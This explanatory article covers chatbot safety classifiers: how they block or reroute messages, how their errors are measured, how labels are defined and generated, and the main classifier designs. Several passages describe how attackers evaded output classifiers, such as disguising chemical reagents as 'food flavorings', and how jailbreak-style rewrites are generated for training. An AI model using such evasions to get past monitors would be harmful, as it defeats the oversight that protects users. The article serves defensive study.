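# Safety classifiers for chatbot messages: how they are built, what they miss, and how their labels are reused for training

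## What a safety classifier decides and how its errors are counted

A safety classifier is a model that reads a message to or from a chatbot and decides whether it breaks a content policy. The policy is the operator's written description of what the chatbot should not take part in, such as threats, help with weapons or encouragement of self-harm. The classifier produces a label ("safe" or "unsafe") or a number, often one for each category of harm, and other software acts on the result. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, runs classifiers beside its Fable 5 model and describes them in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) as "smaller, automated AI systems".

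In the 2010s, researchers trained classifiers to detect abuse in tweets and website comments, and chatbot developers later adopted the method. An annotation-time classifier labels stored or generated text for training, evaluation or review. A deployment-time classifier runs on live conversations and can block, replace or reroute a reply.

### The path of a message

A user who asks a chatbot how to grow a virus in cell culture could be a student, a vaccine researcher or, rarely, somebody who wants a weapon. An input classifier checks the user's message first, and on some systems it also reads other content. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers on that model also check files, web search results and stored memory, so a fetched document can trigger a flag when the user's own words would not.

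If the input passes, the chatbot starts to reply and an output classifier checks the reply. Most chatbots stream their answers a few words at a time, so this check often has to run on unfinished text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the company's flagship model, describes one method for higher-risk uses. A classifier monitors the model's activations, the numbers the network computes to produce each word. When their pattern suggests that harmful text may be coming, the system pauses the stream while a second check examines the content, then either blocks the reply or lets it continue. All conversations also go through a two-tier check that takes less computation. A fast classifier determines only whether the topic is biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, a slower reasoning model compares the reply with a list of threats and blocks it if it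 is high-risk.

A harmful reply can look harmless to a classifier that doesn't see the question that prompted it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers got a chatbot to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which an output classifier, reading only the reply, could not decode. The researchers, at Anthropic, addressed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation before it.

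What happens after a flag is the operator's choice:

- **Block.** The system stops the reply. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page for software developers, says that this can happen before any output or partway through, in which case the developer should discard the fragment.
- **Replace.** The user sees a canned answer. Google, in its guidance for developers, gives the familiar sort of example, an apology from a language model that cannot help with the request.
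- **Send to another model.** A less capable chatbot answers. After Anthropic's update of August 2026, a virology question to Fable 5 still went to Opus 5, which offers less help to someone with bad intentions.
- **Queue for human review.** OpenAI may pass accounts that reach a set level of risk to deeper automated review and in certain cases to people.

A message that triggers no flag passes. The pipeline in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) can block a message, allow it, or escalate it to a larger classifier when the smaller one is unsure.

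The classifier is a separate model from the chatbot, which may also refuse requests because of its own training. OpenAI trains Astra to respond safely to dangerous biology requests and trains the classifiers separately, so that the two safeguards are less likely to fail on the same message. The two kinds of refusal are easy to confuse from outside. Anthropic reports both to developers under the same code, with another field for the category of the classifier that fired. If the chatbot itself refuses a harmless question, that mistake does not count as a classifier error.

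A classifier's misses should be counted separately from failures of the whole system. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. Ash's deployment-time classifier was meant to detect signs of suicide risk or self-harm, which call for help but don't break any rule. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations with such signs that the classifier had missed, though it may have missed others. The chatbot had still offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80, so the audit found three conversations in which the whole system failed.

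### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Many classifiers compute a score, commonly between 0 and 1, that rises with the estimated chance that a message is unsafe. The operator then sets a threshold, and any message that scores above it counts as flagged. Four outcomes are possible:

| | The message is unsafe | The message is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | true positive (TP) | false alarm, or false positive (FP) |
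| **Passed** | miss, or false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The standard measures are ratios of these counts.

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN). This is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags. The miss rate is 1 minus recall.
- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN). This is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP). This is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe.
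- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the smaller of the two. If 1% of messages are unsafe, a classifier that flags everything has 100% recall but 1% precision. The ordinary average of those figures is about 50%, while F1 is about 2%, which better reflects the classifier's failure to separate safe messages from unsafe ones.

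Ten invented messages illustrate what the threshold does. The five unsafe ones score 0.95, 0.80, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.15, and the five harmless ones score 0.70, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 40% | 57% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 75% | 60% | 67% |
| 0.35 | 1 | 2 | 67% | 80% | 73% |

Each lower threshold removes one miss and adds one false alarm. No threshold classifies all ten messages correctly, because one harmless message (0.70) scores higher than three of the unsafe ones. The lowest of the three thresholds has the highest F1 here, but F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, and an operator may not. An operator guarding against help with bioweapons will accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, but in a homework helper, the false alarms from the same threshold would anger users.

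Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many that were very probably harmless. The August update reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. For this update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, made new training data from them and retrained it. A better classifier can reduce both false alarms and misses, whereas a new threshold only trades one for the other. It is hard to judge whether the new version reduced both, because the announcement doesn't include a miss rate. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research content.

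Operators often choose a classifier's threshold based on how many flags they can tolerate. In one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set each system's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, and then measured how often attackers got through. Using the same refusal rate makes the comparison fair, because any classifier can catch more attacks by refusing more conversations.

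The harm from a false alarm also depends on what a flag triggers. In a later version of the same system, a flag from the first classifier only sends the exchange to a second, more accurate one, and the user notices nothing if the second classifier disagrees. The first classifier can therefore have a low threshold. It sends about 10% of traffic to the second stage, which would be far too high if every flag meant a refusal. The pipeline in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* escalates a message to a model that needs more compute when the message's score is within 0.15 of the decision boundary. Narrowing this band escalates fewer messages but lets more unsafe ones through.

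A lower threshold can flag many more conversations without uncovering more failures. In the Ash audit, Stamatis and colleagues had a language model judge each stored conversation four times and used the number of positive votes as a crude score. For the first 10,000 conversations, they flagged any with at least one positive vote, which gave 576. Of those, 318 had only one or two votes, and a later review found none in which a user at risk had gone without crisis resources. The team required three votes for the next 10,000.

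### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of all messages that are unsafe and which no threshold controls. For example, if 1,000 of 1,000,000 messages are unsafe, a classifier with 90% recall flags 900 of them and misses 100. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless messages. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags are correct.

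| | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe messages flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Unsafe messages missed | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 64% |
| F1 | about 15% | about 75% |
| Accuracy (share of all messages judged correctly) | 98.99% | 99.94% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, eleven out of twelve flags fall on harmless messages, because there are 999 harmless messages for every unsafe one. Recall is the same in both columns, so the whole difference in precision comes from how often the classifier flags harmless messages.

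The base rate in this example is realistic. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports self-harm in 0.04% of a sample of user prompts at OpenAI, and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. At a base rate of 0.04%, a self-harm classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 3.5%. Much lower false-alarm rates seem attainable, since the newest system that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged 0.05% of live traffic, counting both correct flags and false alarms.

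In the Ash audit, which gives real counts, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the judge's verdicts and found signs of suicide risk or self-harm in 6. The judge had flagged all 6, along with 5 of the other 594. Its false-alarm rate was therefore 0.8% and its precision was 6 in 11, or 54.5%. Stamatis and colleagues call the setting deliberately cautious, which suits a queue that clinicians will read, where a false alarm takes a few minutes to check. The perfect recall is uncertain, because with only six cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. On a general chatbot with one true case in a thousand conversations instead of one in a hundred, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of only about 11%.

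### Why overall accuracy misleads

The last row of the table above implies that a classifier that never flags anything would judge 999,000 of the million messages correctly, an accuracy of 99.9%. That is higher than the accuracy of the classifier in the first column, which caught 900 unsafe messages. Markov and colleagues met the same problem when they audited the people who labelled their training data. Agreement between labellers and auditors could look arbitrarily high, because nearly all the messages were harmless and nearly everyone agreed about those.

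Averages over both classes hide failures in the same way. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) reports both the F1 on offensive comments and the weighted F1 for classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, of which about nine in ten were safe. The weighted F1 averages the F1s for offensive and safe comments in proportion to how common each class is, so the safe class gets about nine tenths of the weight.

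| Classifier | Weighted F1 | F1 on offensive comments |
|---|---|---|
| fastText (averages the word vectors of a comment) | 94.8% | 71.4% |
| BERT-based (a pre-trained language model) | 96.7% | 83.4% |

The two classifiers differ by less than 2 points on weighted F1, and both seem to have little room for improvement. But they differ by 12 points on F1 for offensive comments, which they were built to detect, and even the better one still needs substantial improvement. Dinan and colleagues therefore preferred the offensive-class F1 and used it in the rest of their work.

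Even that figure depends on the mix of messages on which it was measured. Suppose the better classifier had a precision and a recall of 83.4% each on a test set where one comment in ten was offensive. Its false-alarm rate would be about 1.8%. If only one message in a thousand were offensive in live traffic, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 4% and an F1 of about 8%. A test-set F1 is therefore a poor guide to live performance unless the share of unsafe messages is reported with it. Recall and the false-alarm rate are less affected by a change in that share, as long as the new messages are about as hard to judge as the old ones.

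## How "unsafe" is defined and where the labelled examples come from

Developers can count a classifier's misses and false alarms only after somebody has decided which messages are unsafe. They first write a definition, and then people or language models apply it to the examples that will train and test the classifier. A classifier with 90% recall therefore catches 90% of the messages labelled unsafe under its own developers' definition, and another developer might have defined "unsafe" differently.

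### Definitions from 2019 to 2026

Dinan and colleagues needed a definition that crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, could apply without training. In 2019 they told the workers to treat a message as offensive if it was not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". They kept the wording loose to cover many kinds of unacceptable content without imposing their own view of each, and they used the stranger online to represent a public forum. The drawback is that the label depends on the annotator's idea of good manners, which has little to do with danger, so an annotator might accept a polite explanation of how to purify a nerve agent but would reject a crude joke.

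A year later, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, asked crowdworkers about other people's reactions instead of their own. The workers tried to provoke a chatbot and, for each unsafe reply, guessed what share of the population would find it unsafe: nearly 0%, less than 10%, less than 50% or more than 50%. A worker who took no offence could therefore record that others would. But each answer was one person's guess about a whole population, and the classifiers the team trained on the data had only two outputs, safe and unsafe.

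OpenAI's 2022 classifier sorts text by subject. Markov and colleagues define five categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and divide the first three by severity. The levels for violence are:

- **V2:** extremely graphic violence.
- **V1:** threats, or support for violence.
- **V0:** neutral depictions of violence in context, which the policy allows.

Hateful content has a similar scale, and its lowest level covers quoting a hateful statement to comment on it. Markov and colleagues found that such subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement between annotators. Missing context is still a problem. For example, "I will kill you" counts as violence in this scheme, even though it could be a line from a novel.

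Some current policies are much longer. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to act as a safety classifier, for the games platform Roblox. Its policy has 25 categories. Many are familiar, such as child exploitation, hate speech and suicide, but others, such as asking for donations or directing users to other sites, protect the platform's own rules and business. The paper's example of a topic that depends on the product is dating, which may be fine in one for adults and inappropriate in one for minors. The researchers therefore trained the model to work with categories that were not in its training data, so that an operator can change the policy without retraining from scratch.

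Other current policies cover fewer topics in more detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that preceded Constitutional Classifiers++ at Anthropic. The system's policy is a "constitution", plain-language rules listing both forbidden and allowed content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals, while the allowed ones include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues consider the allowed list essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

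*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly available multilingual guard model, also criticises fixed taxonomies for sorting examples into broad categories without specifying where the boundary lies. HaloGuard's constitution therefore also names legitimate contexts, such as journalism, victim support and legal discussion. OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy already treated sex education, quoted hate speech and neutral accounts of violence as acceptable, so the contrast with older policies is less sharp than this suggests.

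One borderline reply shows how far these definitions differ. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot how it likes Donald Trump. The chatbot answers that it doesn't like him at all and thinks he is a liar. The reply contains no swearing, threats or dangerous information.

| Definition | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
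| OK to send to a stranger (2019) | Depends on the annotator | Some people enjoy talking politics with strangers and others find it rude |
| Share of people who would object (2020) | Probably "less than 50%" | Trump's supporters and opponents can both predict that a sizeable minority would object |
| Sun and colleagues' taxonomy (2021) | Unsafe | The chatbot takes a personal stance on a sensitive topic |
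| OpenAI's categories (2022) | Safe | No category covers political opinion, and the remark targets neither a group nor the user |
| Roblox's categories (2025) | Probably unsafe | One category is "Political Figures and Entities" |
| Anthropic's chemical-weapons constitution (2025) | Safe | The reply has nothing to do with chemical weapons |

Only the 2021 verdict comes from the researchers themselves. The others follow from the published wording, and a trained classifier could decide differently.

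These differences affect test scores too. Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's classifier with Perspective API, a comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. On a test set with OpenAI's labels, OpenAI's classifier led by 0.80 to 0.69 on hate and by 0.74 to 0.52 on violence. On Jigsaw's test comments, Perspective led by 0.98 to 0.93 on toxic comments and by 0.75 to 0.61 on threats. Some of the apparent errors in such a comparison come from differences in policy. The researchers could match some categories only approximately, and they concluded that training and test labels need to follow the same taxonomy.

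### When the conversation decides

An annotator has to label a reply together with what came before it, because the right label can depend on the conversation. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is friendly advice to someone wondering whether to learn the piano, but Dinan and colleagues point out that it is hurtful as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?"

The classifier also needs the earlier conversation and must be able to relate the reply to it. Dinan and colleagues trained classifiers on 3,000 replies that crowdworkers had written to be offensive in context, mixed with safe replies. A BERT-based classifier that received the earlier conversation as a separate segment reached an F1 of 66.4% on offensive replies, compared with 59.0% when it received only the reply. For fastText, adding the conversation reduced F1 from 37.1% to 23.6%, because fastText averages the word vectors of the conversation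 and the reply together, which loses the relation between them.

Sun and colleagues built a dataset, DiaSafety, from replies of this sort. It has about 11,500 pairs of a user's message and a reply, of which 5,181 are unsafe, in five categories:

- **Offending the user:** the reply insults the user by implication, for example through sarcasm.
- **Risk ignorance:** the reply overlooks a danger to the user's mental or physical health.
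- **Unauthorized expertise:** a general-purpose chatbot gives medical advice.
- **Toxicity agreement:** the reply endorses a hateful or violent message.
- **Biased opinion:** the reply expresses prejudice about gender, race or religion.

The Trump example would have belonged to a sixth category, opinions on sensitive topics, but the researchers collected no data for that category because they considered its definition too subjective. A policy can also become outdated quickly. Under the medical category, a chatbot behaves unsafely if it answers whether pneumonia can cause blood in urine, although many people now use chatbots for such questions.

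The pairs of messages and replies came from Reddit, older datasets and chatbots. Annotators first judged each reply without the user's message. Only replies that looked safe went to a second round, where annotators judged them with the message. Sun and colleagues then tested the tools available at the time on a held-out part of the data.

| Tool | Text it read | F1 on unsafe replies | Average F1 over both classes |
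|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | none | 48.1% | 50.8% |
| Detoxify (open-source toxicity classifier) | reply only | 9.9% | 40.1% |
| Detoxify | message and reply | 56.9% | 59.3% |
| Perspective API | reply only | 11.5% | 40.8% |
| Perspective API | message and reply | 57.7% | 58.3% |
| Dinan and colleagues' classifier | message and reply | 55.9% | 59.3% |
| Xu and colleagues' classifier | message and reply | 61.8% | 66.5% |
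| Classifier trained on DiaSafety | message and reply | 84.7% | 85.7% |

The very low scores for tools that read only the reply are unsurprising, because the researchers had removed every reply that looked unsafe by itself. The tools did only slightly better than random labels even when they also had the user's message, which is more informative. Even this small gain is doubtful, because Sun and colleagues attribute it to abusive language in some of the users' messages, which makes a toxicity classifier flag the whole pair. Such a classifier could just as well flag a reply that objects to the abuse.

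The lead of the classifier trained on DiaSafety should be given less weight, because the same team collected its training data and the test data in the same way. Some replies could also be classified without the user's message. In a harder task, where the classifier had to name the category as well, its average F1 was 84.0% with the user's message and 70.6% without it. F1 fell only from 94.5% to 90.9% for medical advice, probably because words about medicines and treatment were enough to identify it, but from 85.2% to 63.0% for sarcasm and other insults to the user.

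Starting from a classifier already trained on toxic comments didn't help. Detoxify, retrained on DiaSafety, reached an average F1 of 79.9%, below the 85.7% of a general language model that had not previously been trained to detect toxicity. Sun and colleagues recommend two separate checks, one for replies that are unsafe by themselves and another for replies that become unsafe in context.

Context remains a problem for much newer systems. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that successful attacks by human testers fell by more than half when the company replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier. The change also required 50% more computation.

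### How several labels become one

People who read the same message under the same definition often disagree. Researchers usually report agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance, such as kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In DiaSafety, it was 0.50 for insults to the user, 0.36 for biased opinions and 0.24 for risk ignorance. If annotators call half of the replies unsafe, two of them would agree 50% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 means that they agree 62% of the time. That is low for a category that includes encouragement of suicide. Xu and colleagues used a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, and found 0.53 when annotators chose between offensive and safe, and 0.41 when they also had to name the type of offence.

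A classifier normally trains on one label per message, so somebody has to merge the annotators' votes. Sun and colleagues gave each pair in these three categories to three annotators and kept the answer that at least two chose. Nandwana and colleagues did much the same in 2025 for their test set, but their three annotators were experts on Roblox's policy. An expert who disagrees about a written policy may have misread it or found a gap in it, while a crowdworker who disagrees about offensiveness may just have a different sensibility.

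Majority voting discards the size of the majority. If 40% of all possible annotators would call a message unsafe, three drawn at random will produce an "unsafe" majority about 35% of the time. A second random group of three would reach a different verdict from the first in about 46% of cases. What a classifier learns from such labels, and how it scores when tested against them, therefore depends partly on chance.

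Voting can also erase a view that a minority consistently holds. If only one annotator in ten belongs to a group that finds a certain phrase demeaning, and nobody else objects to it, a panel of three will label the phrase unsafe less than 3% of the time. Larger panels make this worse, because they reproduce the majority view more reliably. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed offence to minority groups, because they included test examples only when several people agreed and all their annotators were English speakers in the United States. Markov and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Zeerak Waseem in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers, most often because the crowdworkers saw no hate speech where Waseem did. Annotators can also misjudge a dialect they don't speak.

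Some disagreement comes from vague instructions, and developers can reduce it. OpenAI held regular sessions on ambiguous cases and added examples to its guidelines after each. In every category, its auditors then checked ten messages that annotators had labelled undesired, to find false alarms, and ten that the current classifier scored above 50%, to find misses.

Markov and colleagues used the classifier itself to find the remaining labelling mistakes. They split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They flagged messages where the model's prediction differed from the human label and audited a random portion of them. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the flagged messages. These methods make labels more consistent with the auditors' reading of the policy, but they can't establish whether that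 reading is fair to the people the messages are about.

Developers can instead keep every annotator's label. Markov and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, who trained models on the separate labels. These models performed as well as or better than models trained on merged labels, and their uncertainty estimates tracked how much the annotators disagreed. An operator could use such estimates to send contested messages to a human reviewer. It would still have to choose a cut-off for blocking messages, but that choice would be explicit and could be changed later, unlike a majority vote taken before training.

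### Public comment datasets

The easiest labelled examples to obtain are those that somebody else has published. Dinan and colleagues trained their first classifiers on the best known early collection, Wikipedia Toxic Comments, which contains roughly 150,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw assembled it to identify personal attacks. The version that Dinan and colleagues used has seven labels, including "threat", "obscene" and "insult". They merged all except "non-toxic" into one offensive class, so a death threat and a swear word carry the same label.

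Markov and colleagues measured how well such data prepares a classifier for a chatbot company's traffic. They trained on three increasingly large sets, tested each time on messages from OpenAI's users, and scored the results by the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Training data | Self-harm | Hate | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| The same, plus 69,000 curated machine-written examples | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
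| The same, plus 60,000 labelled messages from OpenAI's traffic | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

Public data alone was almost useless for detecting self-harm. The larger amount of data in the last row can't be the main reason for its higher self-harm score, since adding 69,000 machine-written examples had raised that score by only about 0.02. The more likely reason is that OpenAI's traffic differed from the public examples, which often came from Wikipedia or Twitter. Messages in OpenAI's traffic were usually much longer and often contained sample questions and answers meant to steer the model.

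The researchers also tried a training method that penalises a classifier for representing public and production text differently. With only public training data, this method raised the self-harm score from 0.06 to 0.28. With labelled production messages added to the training data, it barely improved the self-harm score and slightly lowered the score for hate.

A classifier can also learn the wrong cues from public data. OpenAI's testers found that an early version of its classifier gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. It also classified the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hateful. The training data contained 21 examples with that phrase, all from one public dataset, and 17 of them were hateful.

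Markov and colleagues recommend public data for a rough first version of the classifier, when a developer has nothing better. Once the developer has enough properly labelled examples, adding academic datasets may make the classifier worse.

### Examples from crowdworkers

Crowdworkers can write conversational messages that no public dataset contains, but what they write depends heavily on the instructions. Dinan and colleagues asked one group simply for offensive messages and received 3,000, many of them obvious. Of these, 18% contained a word from a list of obscenities, and in a sample of 100, 60 were examples of bullying. When another group had to get its messages past a classifier, fewer than 3% contained a listed obscenity.

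Harmless examples need as much care as harmful ones, and they often come from a different source. Dinan and colleagues took theirs from conversations in which two strangers talk about their interests, and had two crowdworkers confirm that each message was safe. Such small talk is easy to distinguish from deliberate insults, so a classifier could do well by recognising chat about pets and hobbies, then fail on an angry but legitimate complaint, which resembles neither group. They also trained on Wikipedia comments, including heated but acceptable ones, which should have reduced this weakness.

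Crowdworkers judge messages by the norms of their place and time. Xu and colleagues warn that annotators from one country won't suffice for other languages and regions, and that developers must keep updating the data as ideas of offensiveness change. Specialised policies are also harder to apply than rules about rudeness, because few people can tell whether a purification step in a chemistry answer would help somebody make a weapon.

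### Examples that language models write

Developers now often have a language model write the examples from the policy. OpenAI did this on a small scale in 2022 for self-harm, where it had found few usable public examples. Its template for GPT-3 specified the narrator, type of text and spelling quality, and required a random word, such as "camera", to vary the results. OpenAI also told the model not to use the phrase "self-harm", so that a classifier couldn't rely on it.

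Sharma and colleagues made the approach the main source of training data for Constitutional Classifiers. Their pipeline has these steps:

1. **Write the constitution.** People list forbidden and allowed categories. Anthropic's announcement of the method gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. **Generate queries.** A "helpful-only" model, one that Anthropic has trained to be useful but not to refuse, writes user messages for all the categories.
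3. **Generate replies.** The same model writes both harmful and harmless replies to these messages.
4. **Remove refusals.** The model sometimes refuses by accident, and a second language model filters out those cases.
5. **Vary the wording.** Software translates and paraphrases the examples, changes the operator's standing instructions to the chatbot, and rewrites messages in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. It also combines these changes.
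6. **Generate new attacks.** A helpful-only model receives descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes further ones, including attacks spread over several messages.
7. **Add ordinary harmless messages.** These come from outside contractors, and their purpose is to keep false alarms down.

Anthropic then fine-tunes the input and output classifiers on the resulting data. The fifth step might translate a query about purifying a restricted chemical into French and put it in alternating capitals, but the query would keep its "harmful" label because its meaning is the same. If the company changes its policy, it can edit the constitution and generate new data, whereas human annotators would have to review the old examples again.

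Labelling generated examples by their prompts assumes that the model wrote what the developers asked for. A model asked for a dangerous answer may write something vague or wrong, and removing refusals doesn't remove those failures. Markov and colleagues tested the effect of these errors by generating twice as many examples as their human-labelled training set contained and giving each the label its prompt implied. Adding them made the classifier worse. The researchers suspected that the errors mattered because they already had plenty of good labels. Generated examples did help for rare categories, where people labelled them. Language models follow instructions much better now than GPT-3 did in 2022, so the result may no longer hold, but it is still a good reason to check the labels.

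Nandwana and colleagues had one model read Roblox's policy and write attacks, three others answer them, and still others judge whether each exchange broke the policy. To check these judges, the researchers used GPT-4o as a reference, having first compared it with human experts. GPT-4o caught 90.4% of the exchanges that the experts considered violations and flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones, for an F1 of 85.6%. These figures imply a precision of about 81%, so nearly one in five of its "unsafe" labels was wrong by the experts' standard. If a judge makes the same mistake consistently, a classifier trained on its labels will probably learn it.

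The most useful harmless examples are often those that closely resemble harmful ones. OpenAI's experiment used curated examples built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which is hateful when the subject is an ethnic group and harmless when it is "black blanket". A classifier can separate such pairs only by using the subject and the insult together. Adding the curated examples raised the classifier's score for detecting hate from 0.42 to 0.55. *HaloGuard 1.0* applies the same idea to whole requests, using harmless prompts that share the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones but differ in intent. Anthropic also expects that targeted examples near the boundary between harmful and harmless could make its classifiers more accurate.

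Machine-written data contains no record of annotator disagreement, because the people who write the constitution decide the contested cases before any examples are generated. If they forget a topic, the generator has no instruction to write about it, and a test set generated from the same constitution will have the same gap.

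## The main classifier designs, from text encoders to probes inside the chatbot

The same labelled examples can train very different classifiers. Some are small models that compute a score in one pass, and others are full language models that write out a verdict. The design that needs the least computation is a single equation applied to numbers the chatbot has already computed. All of them process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

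| Design | Input | Output | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with a classification layer | A message, sometimes with the conversation before it | A score for each label | One pass through a small model |
| Guard model | Instructions, harm categories and the conversation | A written verdict | A pass through a large model, plus one step for each token it writes |
| Classifier that reads the policy | A policy and the content to judge | Written reasoning and a verdict | The same, with many more tokens to write |
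| Streaming classifier | A reply, while the chatbot writes it | A score at each token | A second model runs alongside the chatbot |
| Linear probe | The chatbot's activations | A score at each token | Almost none |

### An encoder with a classification layer

An encoder turns each token of a text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Dinan and colleagues' best classifier in 2019 used BERT, an encoder in which each token's vector draws on the words both before and after it. Google had pre-trained BERT on books and Wikipedia, largely by having it predict missing words. To turn BERT into a classifier, researchers add a layer that multiplies the vector of a special opening token by a set of weights to produce one score per label. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Fine-tuning on labelled messages then adjusts the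 weights of both the new layer and the encoder.

This design is fast because it classifies a message in one pass. However, the added layer has a fixed output for each label, so adding a new category of harm requires a new layer and more training.

A recent encoder puts the labels in the input instead. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, describe a model with 0.3 billion parameters from the company Fastino Labs. It works in four steps:

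1. Software writes the tasks and their possible labels in front of the message, with a marker before each label.
2. The encoder processes the labels and the message together, so each marker's vector depends on both.
3. A small two-layer network turns each marker's vector into a score.
4. For a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", the higher score wins. For harm categories, several of which may apply, every label with a probability of at least 0.5 counts.

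In a single pass, GLiGuard can classify whether a message is safe, whether a reply is a refusal, which of 14 harm categories apply and which of 11 jailbreak strategies a prompt uses. It treats a message as unsafe if the main classifier labels it unsafe or any harm category is flagged. This rule raised the average F1 on five sets of test prompts to 87.7%, from 87.0% with the main classifier alone. On OpenAI's 2022 test set, it lowered F1 from 73.0% to 69.0%, probably because the category labels add false alarms on borderline prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote the category labels for the training data, while people provided the safe and unsafe labels.

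On one graphics processor, GLiGuard classified a 64-token message in 26 milliseconds, while Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard model about 27 times larger, took 426 milliseconds. The larger model's average F1 was only 1.0 point higher on prompts and 1.4 points higher on replies. GLiGuard's speed advantage would probably be smaller in a production system, because Zaratiana and colleagues ran the guard models with a general-purpose research library. A version of Qwen3Guard with half as many parameters took just as long, which suggests that software overhead accounted for much of the time.

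GLiGuard does badly when a message's wording is a poor guide to its meaning. It flagged the fragment "Like a gun?" as violence and missed harmful requests inside long fictional stories. It also judges each prompt without the earlier conversation. An operator can choose among the tasks and labels GLiGuard learned in training, but the researchers leave tests with other label sets to future work.

### A guard model that writes its verdict

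In 2023, Meta's Llama Guard introduced a different approach that treats classification as text generation. The developer fills in a template with instructions, a list of harm categories and the conversation, and the model generates either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the harm category. This lets the developer start from a language model that already handles slang, many languages and long conversations.

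A developer can use the probability that the model gives to "unsafe" as the next word as a score. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes such probabilities as uncalibrated, meaning that a score of 0.9 doesn't imply that nine in ten messages with that score are unsafe. An operator can still apply a threshold to the scores, but has to choose it by measuring errors on its own traffic.

Later guard models vary the output. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, adds a "controversial" label for content on which policies differ, and one of its two variants scores replies as they stream. Google's ShieldGemma writes only yes or no, which saves a lot of time because the whole model has to run again for each additional token. In the GLiGuard speed test, the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma took 85 milliseconds on a 64-token message, a fifth of the time that the smaller Qwen3Guard-8B needed.

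A smaller guard model can be more accurate than a larger one. GLiGuard's average F1 on the test prompts was 87.7%, compared with 69.6% for the much larger ShieldGemma. On OpenAI's test set, however, ShieldGemma scored 80.5% and GLiGuard 69.0%. Differences between the policies behind the test sets may partly explain these results, as they did when Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's classifier with Perspective.

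Some newer guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 127,000 examples containing 460,000 reasoning steps, then trained them further on difficult cases. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 20.84 points higher in F1 than Llama Guard 3, which is the same size, across 13 benchmarks. The two models also had different training data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reasoning.

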